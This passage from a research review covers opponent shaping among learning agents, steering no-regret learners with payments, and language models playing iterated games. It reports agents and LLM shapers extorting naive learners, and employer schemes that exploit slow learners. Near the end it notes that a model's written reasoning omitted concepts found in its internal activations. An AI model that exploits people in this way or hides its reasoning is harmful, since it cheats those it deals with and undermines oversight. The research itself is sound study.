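Meulemans and colleagues confirmed this by varying the number of predicted steps. Pairs of LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead, but with 20 steps they earned little because they tried to extort each other. A new naive learner that faced one of these 20-step strategies learned to cooperate on unfair terms, so the agents had not simply gone back to defecting. Payoffs recovered when the researchers added the ordinary gradient against the opponent's real strategy.

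### Learning from sampled games

In most games no formula gives the payoffs, so agents have to learn from the games they play. A naive learner usually plays a batch of games in parallel before it updates its strategy. A controller's move in one of them affects the rest of that game and, through the learner's update, every later game in the batch. Meulemans and colleagues derive a training rule from this, called COALA-PG (for "co-agent learning-aware policy gradients"). With B games in parallel, it credits each move with

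(1/B) × (the controller's payoff in the rest of the current game) + (its average payoff per parallel game in all later games).

The rule then adds up the effects of all the moves in the batch, since each move changes the learner only a little. M-FOS's rule omits the factor of 1/B in the first term, so with 16 parallel games it gives immediate payoffs 16 times too much weight, which favors defection.

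In the experiment, agents played 20 successive games of ten rounds with each opponent, without being told whether that opponent was a naive learner. Naive learners made up 75% of the opponents. COALA-PG agents cooperated with each other and extorted the naive learners, exploiting their cooperation most heavily toward the end. Agents trained with M-FOS's rule all ended up defecting. COALA-PG agents also ended up defecting when the researchers removed the naive learners.

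### Adapting within a single game

In these experiments, the researchers still decide which agent is naive and which is a controller. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) shows that one agent can play both roles. Its agents are sequence models, neural networks that choose each move based on the whole game so far. Each game lasts 100 rounds. An agent plays half its training games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy with five random probabilities. It has to work out from the moves played what kind of opponent it faces.

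Weis and colleagues trained agents with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and with their own method, predictive policy improvement (PPI). In PPI, the network learns to predict how games continue. Before each move, it simulates the next 15 rounds and shifts toward the move that leads to the higher payoff. With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other.

To find out why, the researchers first trained a PPI agent only against random fixed strategies. It learned to recognize its opponent's strategy and switch to the best response within a single game, while its network stayed the same. In effect, it was a naive learner that learned during the game instead of between games.

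Weis and colleagues then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by making cooperation its best response while keeping the larger share for itself. The new agent earned about 0.9 per round, slightly less than the payoff for mutual cooperation. In the A2C version of this test, the new agent earned about 1.25, but its play was so irregular that the researchers suspect it used a more complex strategy than extortion.

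Finally, two of the extortioners trained against each other. Within each game, each responded to the other's pressure by cooperating more, and training then reinforced the change. The PPI agents settled on cooperation. The A2C agents moved toward it at first but in some runs fell back into mutual defection, so this last step is less reliable than the others.

The full training mix maintains all these pressures. Partway through training, agents began their games by trying to extort their opponents, and cooperation between learning agents then rose. The agents defected against fixed strategies that didn't reciprocate.

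Two further tests show that cooperation depends on agents adapting during the game. In one, Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies, so agents had no reason to learn to adapt. In the other, they kept the mix of opponents but told each agent at the start whether it faced another learning agent or a fixed strategy, including the strategy's exact probabilities. Both tests ended in mutual defection. An agent that already knows its opponent doesn't have to learn from the opponent's moves, so the opponent can do little to shape its learning.

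*The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) reports a similar effect among agents that choose their partners. Knowing their partners' identities made cooperation less likely, but for a different reason. A cooperator had to learn a separate response to each partner to avoid being exploited, while a defector could profit by learning to exploit just one. Agents relied less on identity when they could see the last five or ten moves.

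Weis and colleagues expect their mechanism to apply to large language models, because these models also adapt to their recent input. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) tests shaping between such models in the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and two other games.

### A simpler route: Advantage Alignment

Advantage Alignment builds reciprocity into the learning rule. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) assume that every agent tries to maximize its own payoff, and that the other player chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ). Here Q is the long-run payoff that player expects from the action, and β is how strongly it responds to differences in payoff.

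The controller can therefore encourage an action by making it pay. To do this, the rule replaces the controller's advantage A¹ (how much better than average a move is for it) with

A¹(t) + βγ × [ Σ over earlier rounds k of γ^(t−k) A¹(k) ] × A²(t).

Here A²(t) is the other player's advantage from what happens in round t, and γ is a discount factor, which gives later payoffs less weight.

Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9, and cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the controller and 2 for the other player. If the other player cooperated in the last round and this gave the controller an advantage of 1, cooperation's score under the rule is −1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.62, so the controller cooperates more. If the other player defected and the controller's advantage was −1, the score is −2.62, so the controller cooperates less. In Duque and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma experiments, the agents learned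 something close to tit-for-tat.

LOLA's correction requires second derivatives, but Duque and colleagues prove that the correction is also built from products of the two players' advantages, under a condition on how the strategies are parameterized. Their own rule needs only the advantages. For more than two players, the formula in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* adds one such product for each opponent.

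The method worked in larger games too. In one, two agents each ask for between 0 and 5 units of every item. An agent that asks for p units when the other asks for q gets p/max(5, p + q) times its value for the item. Suppose there are two items, and each agent values a different one at 5 and the other at 1. If both agents ask for 5 units of each item, each earns 3. If both ask for 5 of their favorite and 1 of the other, each earns 4.33, but either could raise its own payoff to 4.67 by asking for 5 of both.

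Ordinary reinforcement learners asked for as much as they could. Agents that trained on the sum of both players' payoffs cooperated with each other, but selfish agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents started with high demands, gradually began cooperating with each other, and did not let a constant defector exploit them.

Duque and colleagues also tested a game in which seven agents harvest apples that stop growing back if the agents pick too many. Five were copies of the trained agent and two were greedy. The Advantage Alignment agents scored 1.63 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a selfish baseline. The next best method scored 0.94. That result comes from the best of ten training runs.

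The controller has to know the other player's payoffs to estimate A². *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) addresses the harder problem of getting a defector to cooperate when the agent learns only from its own reward.

Duque and colleagues also prove that their correction is zero when the players are already at a Nash equilibrium. This makes good outcomes stable, but unconditional mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium too, so the correction does not push agents out of it. A mixed population does push them out, because mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium there.

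### When neither side yields

In Lu and colleagues' version of chicken, one driver loses at most 1 point to the other unless they crash. The LOLA agents averaged −85.96, which means they crashed about 86% of the time. Two naive learners averaged about 0, and two M-FOS agents averaged −0.01.

If both drivers are going straight, each would gain 99 points by swerving, and a naive learner follows that incentive. A LOLA agent also predicts that its opponent is about to swerve, because the agent's going straight gives the opponent a strong reason to do so. When both agents predict this, both keep going straight. The prediction is wrong every time, but LOLA has no way to learn that its opponent isn't naive.

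In the prisoner's dilemma, controllers influence each other by rewarding cooperation, and both can earn the reward at the same time. In chicken, each controller threatens the other instead, and benefits from the threat only if the other gives in.

*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020) compares the two games using agents that can predict how their opponent will act against them. Each agent must sometimes act without making a prediction, since otherwise they would predict each other's predictions forever. The agents play one round at a time and update their strategies after each, using either LOLA or SOS, a variant of LOLA that weakens the shaping term when it conflicts with the rest of the update.

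In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation was almost certain when LOLA agents expected the opponent's learning steps to be about three times their actual size. When they expected much smaller steps, they behaved like naive learners and defected. So openness doesn't rule out cooperation, even though identity labels prevented cooperation in Weis and colleagues' experiment. Hutter's agents could see each other's decisions, but those decisions still responded to the other player.

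Chicken was much less predictable. For some step sizes, both LOLA agents usually swerved. When Hutter used the simplified formulas from the original LOLA and SOS papers with large expected steps, both kinds of agent tended to crash. With two naive learners, one always swerved and the other always went straight, and small differences in their starting strategies determined which one swerved.

An imbalance between the players also mattered more in chicken. Hutter gave one agent an expected step size three times its opponent's. This brought no advantage in the prisoner's dilemma, but in chicken the agent that expected larger steps made its opponent swerve almost every time. It earned close to the maximum of 40 points, compared with 30 for mutual swerving.

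A less farsighted agent can beat a more farsighted one by moving first. In the game of chicken, LOLA beat the more farsighted M-FOS until M-FOS could choose its initial strategy.

The value of being able to adapt therefore depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents that respond to each other can draw each other into cooperation. But if one stops learning, as in Weis and colleagues' frozen-agent test, the agent still learning can extort it. In chicken, a driver who visibly cannot change course has the advantage, as long as the other driver still can.

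### Whether the cooperation is fair

Controllers with similar abilities tend to share the gains about equally in the prisoner's dilemma. In Hutter's experiments, the better-off LOLA agent averaged 29.19 and the other 28.74, although their strategies clearly differed. The better-off agent often defected when it acted without predicting its opponent, while the other was more forgiving.

In Meulemans and colleagues' mixed groups, the controllers that cooperated with each other extorted the naive learners. Their cooperation with each other depended on also training against naive learners.

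The same paper examines how two agents divide work in CleanUp-lite, a small game. Agents earn points by picking apples, but apples grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river, which earns nothing. An agent can also "zap" the other to freeze it for five steps. COALA-PG agents got naive learners to do more of the cleaning and to zap less. The naive learners still earned more than they did with agents trained by other methods, because there were more apples. When two COALA-PG agents played each other, they divided the cleaning more evenly than agents trained by the other methods did.

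However, a higher combined score can leave the learner with less. In the token-collecting game, Khan and colleagues found that a naive learner earned 21.5 points alongside Shaper, compared with 23.9 alongside M-FOS. The combined score was still higher with Shaper, because Shaper earned 22.4 points and M-FOS earned 15.5.

The willingness to resist that causes crashes in chicken can also win a fairer deal. Hutter shows this in an ultimatum game, where a proposer either splits $10 evenly or offers $2 and keeps $8. A naive responder always moves toward accepting the $2, since it otherwise gets nothing. A LOLA responder sometimes becomes less willing to accept, because once its chance of accepting falls below 5/8, the proposer earns more from an even split. An SOS responder keeps moving toward accepting the $2, although its more cautious rule spares it some needless conflicts.

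## Steering learners by paying them

The controllers in the last two sections influenced learners through their own moves. A controller outside the game can instead change the payoffs. For example, a marketplace can pay its sellers a bonus, a government can subsidize solar panels, and an employer can pay for results. Steering is trivial with an unlimited budget, because the controller can pay learners to do anything. The research therefore looks at how little the controller can spend and still steer them.

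### A promise that costs almost nothing

In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. If both hunt stag, each gets 4. A hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other does, and a lone stag hunter gets 0. The game has two Nash equilibria without randomization, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. Hunting stag gives a higher expected payoff than hunting hare only if the other hunter hunts stag more than 75% of the time, so two multiplicative-weights learners that start by choosing at random both end up hunting hare.

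Suppose a controller promises each hunter 3.1 for hunting stag alone and 0.1 if both hunt stag. A hunter's payoffs, including the payments, are then:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hunt stag | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

Stag is now the better choice whatever the other hunter does, so both learners move to it. From then on nobody hunts stag alone, and the controller pays each hunter only 0.1 per round.

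The idea comes from Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz, who showed in the early 2000s that a controller can support any pure Nash equilibrium (one in which no player randomizes) by promising payments it doesn't have to make once everyone complies. In the stag hunt, their version promises a lone stag hunter exactly 3, with no bonus. A hunter whose partner hunts hare then gets 3 either way, so two learners could keep hunting hare forever without regret.

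*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026) adds the small bonus to break the tie. Its theorem, first presented in 2024, covers learners that use any no-regret algorithm. As the game gets longer, the average payment goes to zero, and so does the share of rounds in which the learners stray from the chosen equilibrium. The controller has to know the game and an upper limit on the learners' regret.

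The proof is short. If the bonus is α, a learner adds at least α to its regret each time it hunts hare, so a learner with total regret R hunts hare in at most R/α rounds. The controller pays each hunter at most α per round, plus 3 whenever the other one hunts hare. Over n rounds, that is at most αn + 3R/α. A smaller bonus is cheaper in every round but lets the learners stray for longer, and the best compromise is α = √(3R/n). With Hartline's regret bound for multiplicative weights, this gives the following limits per hunter:

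| Rounds | Bonus | Share of rounds hunting hare | Average payment | Total payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.47 | 16% | 0.95 | 9,500 |
| 1 million | 0.14 | 4.8% | 0.29 | 288,000 |
| 100 million | 0.045 | 1.5% | 0.09 | 9 million |

The average payment shrinks, but the total keeps growing.

### Why a fixed budget fails

The total payment has to grow because learners can wait until the money runs out. Suppose the controller has 300 points to spend. To make stag attractive to a hunter whose partner hunts hare, it must offer at least 3. Two learners could both hunt hare whenever the offer is lower, and otherwise have one of them hunt stag alone and collect the payment. After at most 100 such rounds the budget is gone, and they hunt hare for the rest of the game. Those 100 rounds add only a fixed amount to their regret, which is negligible per round in a long game. Zhang, Farina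 and colleagues use learners of this kind to prove that no fixed total is enough.

Games with several moves cause another difficulty if the controller sees only the moves that players actually make. Zhang, Farina and colleagues give the example of a stag hunt in which many players move in turn. The controller can reward a lone stag hunter in only two kinds of situation. One also arises regularly when everyone hunts stag, so the controller would have to keep paying. The other is so rare that a reward there must be very large to have any effect. As a result, no single cap on individual payments works for every such game, but steering is still possible if the cap rises slowly with the length of the game. In most of the games they simulated, a cap of 8 or less was enough.

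### Adding recommendations

Payments alone can't reliably lead learners to an equilibrium in which they randomize. The learners may instead settle into an equilibrium without randomization, unless the controller keeps paying substantial amounts to prevent it.

The controller can solve this by doing the randomizing itself. It draws an outcome, privately recommends an action to each player, and promises the same payments for following the recommendation. A traffic light works like this in the game of chicken. If the controller tosses a coin to decide which driver to send straight and which to tell to swerve, neither gains by disobeying, because the driver told to swerve would crash and the driver told to go straight would lose a point. With recommendations, the theorem extends to all equilibria of this kind, called correlated equilibria.

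### Outcomes with a permanent price

The promise to the stag hunters becomes cheap because hunting stag together is already an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player whose partner cooperates gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. The controller must therefore pay each player at least 2 in every round for as long as it wants them both to cooperate. If it stops paying, no-regret learners go back to defecting.

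Whether this is worth the money depends on what the controller wants. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) consider plans of recommendations and payments under which each player does best by complying, and calculate the highest value any such plan gives the controller after subtracting payments. No controller can guarantee more than this in the long run against every no-regret learner, and they give a method that approaches this value.

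In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose the controller wants to maximize the players' combined payoff but counts its own payments as a cost.

| Outcome | Combined payoff | Payments needed | Net value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both defect | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| One cooperates, one defects | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both cooperate | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Paying for mutual cooperation is no better than doing nothing. The best plan is to have the players take turns cooperating while the other defects, and to pay the cooperator 1 point each round. Each player then averages 3 points per round, as much as mutual cooperation would give them without payments, and the controller spends 1 point per round instead of the 4 needed for mutual cooperation.

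Better information can't always replace payments either. In *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players*, Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues (2025) study two investors who don't know whether times are good or bad. The controller knows and can send them signals. Suppose good and bad times are equally likely. An investor gets 1 for investing alone and nothing for staying out. If both invest, each gains 2 in good times and loses 3 in bad times, an average loss of 0.5.

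The controller wants both to invest in every round. Signals can change how much the investors know about the times, but not the average return from investing. If both always invest, investing must lose money on average after at least one signal, and a learner that keeps a separate record for each signal will stop investing when it sees that signal. The controller therefore has to pay each investor an average of at least 0.5 per round indefinitely, even if its signals reveal nothing. The guarantee that Yorulmaz and colleagues give for their scheme requires a payment of more than 3 in this example, enough to make investing worthwhile even in bad times. They also show that explaining the signals before play begins can give the learners a better starting point, which speeds up steering by a constant factor but doesn't remove the need to pay.

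### When the controller doesn't know the payoffs

A controller that knows exactly how an agent responds can plan its prices or recommendations to steer the agent. Brown, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2024), in *Online Stackelberg Optimization via Nonlinear Control*, show that if the controller can always nudge the agent's behavior slightly in any direction, its total shortfall against the best steady state grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. But an outside controller often doesn't know what the learners want.

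Raising the payment for an action until the learner switches to it is an unreliable way to measure the learner's preference, because learners respond to accumulated payoffs and earlier offers affect how they react to the current one. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* describes a better method. Suppose a learner has two actions, A and B, and A is worth 0.3 more to it. The controller starts by paying 1 for either action. After each round, it slightly lowers the payment for the action the learner just chose and raises the other by the same amount. Over a long game, the payments average about 0.85 for A and 1.15 for B, and the difference between them is about the 0.3 by which the learner prefers A.

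A learner can't defeat this method by always choosing A, because the payment for B would keep rising, and so would the learner's regret. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* proves that steering a learner through moves alone offers no such guarantee.

With several learners, the controller studies one at a time and pays the others to keep their actions fixed. It also sends each learner a signal identifying the current test, so that the learner keeps a separate record for each test. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that halving the error takes about four times as many rounds and about four times the total payment.

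Their controller must learn the whole game before it starts steering, and the learning method covers only games in which everyone moves once, at the same time. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) extends the approach to games with several moves, where the controller sees only each round's outcome. The controller learns the payoffs, improves its recommendations and steers the players, all during the same game.

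To find the price at which a learner will take an action, the controller keeps a range of possible prices and tests two prices inside it. If the range is 0 to 1, it tests 0.25 and 0.75, each for many rounds and under a new signal. If the learner takes the action in at least three-quarters of the rounds, the price is roughly high enough. If it does so in at most a quarter, the price is roughly too low. Results in between are inconclusive, but the two prices are far enough apart that at least one test is conclusive. In a game with a single learner, each pair of tests cuts the range by at least a sixth.

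In a game of a million rounds, the controller uses about 32,000 rounds for such tests and the rest for steering. Apart from logarithmic factors, the players' deviations and the controller's shortfall from the best equilibrium shrink in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of rounds. Average payments shrink only with the eighth root, so halving them takes 256 times as many rounds. The controller must also promise very large payments. With two players and a million rounds, it offers about 90 points to a player who follows a recommendation when the other doesn't, although the game's own payoffs never exceed 1.

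Yorulmaz and Başar tested the method in 20 simulated runs of a stag hunt. The players learned to follow recommendations within the first few updates, long before the recommendations were good. The controller at first recommended stag and hare about equally often, and only gradually moved toward recommending that both players hunt stag. In ten runs of Kuhn poker, a very small two-player version of poker, deviations, payments and the controller's shortfall all declined over 50,000 steering rounds after fluctuating at first.

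These guarantees require each learner to have low regret separately for each signal, a stronger condition than ordinary low regret. Yorulmaz and Başar leave relaxing this assumption to future work.

### Agents that learn what to pay

Machine-learning researchers had already trained agents to find good incentives by experience. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018), Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor added a planning agent that hands out rewards and punishments and, like LOLA, anticipates how they will change the players' next learning step. It produced cooperation in simple games where the players would otherwise mostly have learned to defect. In some of these games, cooperation continued after the researchers switched the planner off. Others needed continuing incentives, though in shrinking amounts. (The price of 2 per round in the prisoner's dilemma applies to no-regret learners in the long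 run. A learner that changes its strategy in small steps may go on cooperating for a while on less.)

In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), Yang, Li and colleagues let the players themselves reward one another. Each agent learned to give rewards based on how they would change the others' behavior and how that change would affect its own payoff. These agents did better than ordinary reinforcement learners and earlier opponent-shaping agents, often because they settled on a nearly optimal division of labor.

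### Paying well, then paying nothing

New employees often learn from experience what their employer rewards, and an employer can take advantage of how slowly they learn. In an example from *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024), a worker chooses how hard to work on a project in each round. A success is worth 1 to the employer, who can pay the worker only for successes.

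| Effort | Chance of success | Cost to the worker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Hard | 1 | 1/2 |

The worker is willing to make a moderate effort if a success pays at least 1/3, and to work hard if it pays at least 2/3. At either rate, the employer earns an average of 1/3 of a point per round, or 400 points over 1,200 rounds, and no constant rate earns it more.

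Now suppose the worker is a mean-based learner, which nearly always chooses the effort level with the highest total past payoff. The employer pays slightly more than 2/3 for the first half of the game and nothing for the second half.

| Rounds | Pay per success | Effort | Employer earns | Worker earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–600 | 2/3 | Hard | 200 | 100 |
| 601–1,200 | 0 | Moderate | 300 | −100 |

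At round 600, hard and moderate effort each have a total of about 100. When the pay stops, the total for hard effort falls by 1/2 per round and the total for moderate effort by 1/6, so the worker switches to moderate effort. The total for moderate effort stays above zero until the last round, so the worker keeps working without pay. The employer earns 500 points and the worker ends with 0.

Guruganesh and colleagues prove that when a project can only succeed or fail, no plan does better against every mean-based worker than paying a constant rate and then nothing, or a constant rate throughout. The employer gains by making any payment early, because an early payment costs the same as a late one but counts toward the worker's totals for longer. With more than two possible outcomes, the employer can sometimes do better by also changing which outcomes it rewards.

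The plan depends on knowing when the job will end. If work continues after round 1,200, the employer has to start paying again. It can return to the 1/3 rate, but the 100 extra points then amount to less per round the longer the job lasts. Guruganesh and colleagues show that if the range of possible end dates is wide enough, no plan can guarantee even a small percentage gain over a constant contract at every date in that range.

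The worker can also gain from such a plan. Suppose that a third level, light effort, succeeds 1/8 of the time and costs 0.01, while moderate effort now costs 0.31 and hard work 0.76. The employer's best constant contract pays 0.08 per success, just enough to cover the cost of light effort. Over 900 rounds, the employer earns about 104 and the worker earns nothing. If the employer instead pays slightly over 0.90 per success for 800 rounds and nothing for the last 100, the worker works hard for the first 800 rounds and moderately for the rest. The employer then earns 130 and the worker 81.

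The employer stops there because the worker is about to drop to light effort, which would lower the employer's average. The worker therefore keeps most of its early earnings. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that with many effort levels, the gains for both sides can become arbitrarily large compared with the best constant contract.

A no-swap-regret worker would soon stop working for nothing, so the employer would have no reason to depart from the best constant contract. In this last example, the worker would lose all 81 of its points by switching to the better learning rule.

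### Help or exploitation

Steering can harm learners even when the payments only add to their payoffs. In the stag hunt, the controller can reverse its promise and offer 1.1 for hunting hare while the other hunter hunts stag, and 0.1 if both hunt hare. Hare is then always the better choice, and two learners who had been getting 4 each from hunting stag together end up with 3.1 each. In a longer game, the controller can shrink the bonus and bring them down almost to 3. The learners have no regret of any kind, because hunting hare was the best reply in every round.

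Whether steering helps or exploits a learner here depends on how the learner's total payoff compares with what it would have received without the steering. The original promise raises each hunter's payoff from 3 to about 4, and the reversed one, which leads the hunters to hare, lowers it from 4 to about 3. Honesty is not a reliable test, because the hunters would make the same choices under either promise if they knew the controller's whole plan, even though the reversed promise harms them. The unpaid worker would quit if it knew the plan, but the worker in the second contract gains from a plan that relies on its slowness.

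For the worker in the first contract, the answer depends on which constant contract the employer would otherwise have offered. Two constant contracts tie as the most profitable for the employer, but over 1,200 rounds the worker would have earned 200 points under one and nothing under the other.

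## Language models as the learners

The learners in the theory follow a known rule, such as multiplicative weights. Large language models are not programmed with such a rule, and an agent built on one can learn in several places. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of agent as a model plus a "harness", the code that assembles its prompts, runs its tools and tracks its state.

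### Where the learning happens

A language model learns most quickly through its context, the text it reads before each move. If this text lists the earlier rounds, the model can respond to them without changing its weights. The harness can also carry notes or revised instructions from one session to the next. A developer can also train the weights on past interactions, but this is the slowest route. Retraining after every session is prohibitively expensive, and fine-tuning on a few recent interactions erodes a model's general abilities, as *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) points out.

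| What changes | When | Closest learner in the theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text in the context | During a game | One that responds to the history of play, such as fictitious play |
| Notes and instructions in the harness | Between sessions | The same, with a longer memory |
| The model's weights | When a developer retrains the model | A naive learner |

A language model agent can closely resemble a fictitious-play learner. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) describes a negotiating agent that predicts its opponent from the opponent's average past behavior, as if the opponent never changed.

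But a model can also reason about whole strategies. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that a reasoning model will eventually reach a Nash equilibrium if it updates its beliefs about the opponent's strategy and learns to best-respond to those beliefs. A model that considers only the next payoff should generally fail to sustain cooperation, while one that also plans for later rounds should succeed. So the same model could compare single actions or whole strategies, depending on how it reasons.

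### The regret of language models

In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the external regret of GPT-4 and other models, mainly in tasks where the model saw the payoff of every action after each round. In most of these tasks, including repeated games, regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, as it would for a no-regret learner. But they also found simple cases where GPT-4's regret grew as fast as the number of rounds, and they left open whether language models are no-regret learners.

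They suggest that the good results may occur because a model, under certain assumptions about the human decisions in its training data, would behave like follow-the-perturbed-leader. This no-regret rule adds random noise to each action's total past payoff and picks the action with the highest result. It is mean-based because it almost never picks an action that is further behind than the noise can make up. A controller could therefore exploit such a learner with plans like the one for the three-action game.

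Park and colleagues also propose training models to minimize regret directly. They prove that for a very small model, this can produce a follow-the-regularized-leader rule, which a controller may still be able to manipulate. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) extends the idea to swap regret, which would prevent that manipulation. This result is also for a minimal one-layer model, much simpler than a working chatbot.

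### Shaping a model through its training

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Marta Emili Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether one language model can shape another whose weights are changing. Both players were copies of the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma 2, and each chose its move by writing a single letter. The learner's prompt gave the payoffs and the outcome of the previous round. After every episode of 20 rounds, the training algorithm PPO adjusted the learner's weights to raise its payoff.

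The shaper's weights changed only after a trial of five episodes, so its training took into account how its moves had affected the learner over five updates. Its prompt also listed how often each outcome had occurred during the trial, which gave it indirect evidence of how the learner was changing. (The method, ShapeLLM, adapts M-FOS and Shaper to language models.)

In this prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5. In chicken, each driver gets 2 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. If neither swerves, they crash and each loses 5. The table shows average payoffs per round over the 100 games each pair played after training.

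| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper exploited the learner in all three senses. It outscored the learner, earned far more than its Stackelberg value of 1 and pushed the learner well below its security level of 1. A fixed extortioner could not have done this. It has to leave the learner with at least 1, so with these payoffs even the harshest one earns at most about 3.67. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally lowered it slowly until the shaper was taking almost everything.

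In matching pennies, the players ended up on heads–heads and tails–tails about equally often, so the learner still used both sides but had become predictable. In chicken, the shaper earned 3, its Stackelberg value, which is what it could have gained by openly committing to go straight. Two naive learners also ended with one driver going straight and the other swerving, but which one went straight varied from run to run.

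The researchers checked whether the shaper's advantage came simply from its longer prompt. They gave one of two naive learners a count of outcomes, reset after each episode. This made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In chicken, the better-informed player averaged 2.60 and the other 1.38, but the models had started out with a bias toward that outcome. When the researchers changed the letters that stood for the other player's moves, the bias reversed and the better-informed player got 1 to the other's 3. A shaper facing the same opponent earned 2.99.

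This leaves untested another possible cause, the shaper's slower learning. The shaper updated its weights once for every five updates by the learner and, in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, used a learning rate one-tenth as high. In chicken especially, a player may win simply because it changes slowly.

The learner's score of 0.10 also reflects poor learning, because constant defection would have earned it at least 1. It may have learned poorly because a model that nearly always writes the same letter rarely tries the other. In a variant that listed the actions in reverse order, both models began by choosing the same action about 99% of the time. In some runs, their play didn't change until the researchers added a reward for exploring.

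The results were otherwise robust. In the prisoner's dilemma, shapers earned between 3.95 and 3.99 against learners whose initial cooperation rate was roughly 75%, 50% or 25%. The result was weakest when the prompt showed the payoffs as a table, with the shaper averaging 3.50 and the learner 0.53.

Shaping helped both players when their interests were closer. In a stag hunt that gave players 4 each for hunting stag together and 1 each for hunting hare, nine out of ten pairs of naive learners settled on hare, and the average payoff was 1.30. With a shaper, both players averaged 3.96. In a modified prisoner's dilemma that doubled the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, the shaper averaged 5.88 and the learner 2.86, compared with 1 each without shaping. Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs worked less well, because it made cooperating with a defector the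 shaper's best move.

### Unmodified models against extortioners

Most language models in use have fixed weights and can adapt only within a conversation or through stored notes. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had five small open models play 30-round games against the same four programs, some extortionate and some generous, that the students in Kiel and Hamburg had faced. The table shows how much more the players cooperated with the generous programs than with the extortionate ones.

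| Player | Difference in cooperation (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 53 |
| Students | 34 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 33 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, average | −3 |

The first two models in the table withdrew their cooperation when the program exploited them, about as clearly as the students did or more clearly. Their games against extortioners ended mostly in mutual defection, which left the extortioners with little. Llama instead cooperated 28 percentage points more often after being exploited than after mutual cooperation. Olmo, Llama and Gemma hardly distinguished between the two kinds of program overall, so a controller would have little reason to offer them generous terms.

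Qwen's written reasoning shows why it defected so readily. It often assumed that the opponent would cooperate with some probability p, calculated that cooperating would earn 3p and defecting 4p + 1, and concluded that defecting was better for any p. A learner that compares single actions reasons this way. Jung and colleagues then added one sentence to the prompt reminding the models that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total over the whole game. Qwen's difference rose from 53 to 80 points, mainly because it kept cooperating with generous programs, but the reminder did not help Llama.

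### From "always cooperates" to defection

A model that correctly identifies its opponent may use that knowledge to exploit it. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 played 250 games of 30 rounds against five fixed strategies. The prompt showed only the last ten rounds. The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning after each sentence and measured which opponent it identified and which move it favored.

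In one game against a player who always cooperates, the model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23. Its reasoning in round 14 began with ten sentences that mostly repeated the prompt and leaned toward cooperating. It then identified that the opponent had cooperated in almost every round, reread the history several times, and by about the 34th sentence had concluded that the opponent always cooperates. It switched to defecting within about five more sentences. Across all games against this opponent, the model's belief about the opponent typically settled 40% of the way through the reasoning, and its decision settled only near the end.

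Defecting is the best response to a player who always defects, but the same habit greatly lowers the model's payoff against tit-for-tat. Once both players have defected for ten rounds, tit-for-tat looks exactly like constant defection, and the model increasingly mistook it for constant defection and kept defecting. It misidentified tit-for-tat in almost half the rounds, and in about 95% of these it had considered the right answer earlier in its reasoning and then dropped it. A tit-for-tat controller can therefore fail to teach this model to cooperate, even though cooperation would earn it more, because the evidence that would identify tit-for-tat is no longer in the prompt.

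The model's written reasoning is also incomplete. The researchers found signs of concepts such as exploitation and punishment in its internal activations even where they did not appear in its text.

### Training models to cooperate without being exploited

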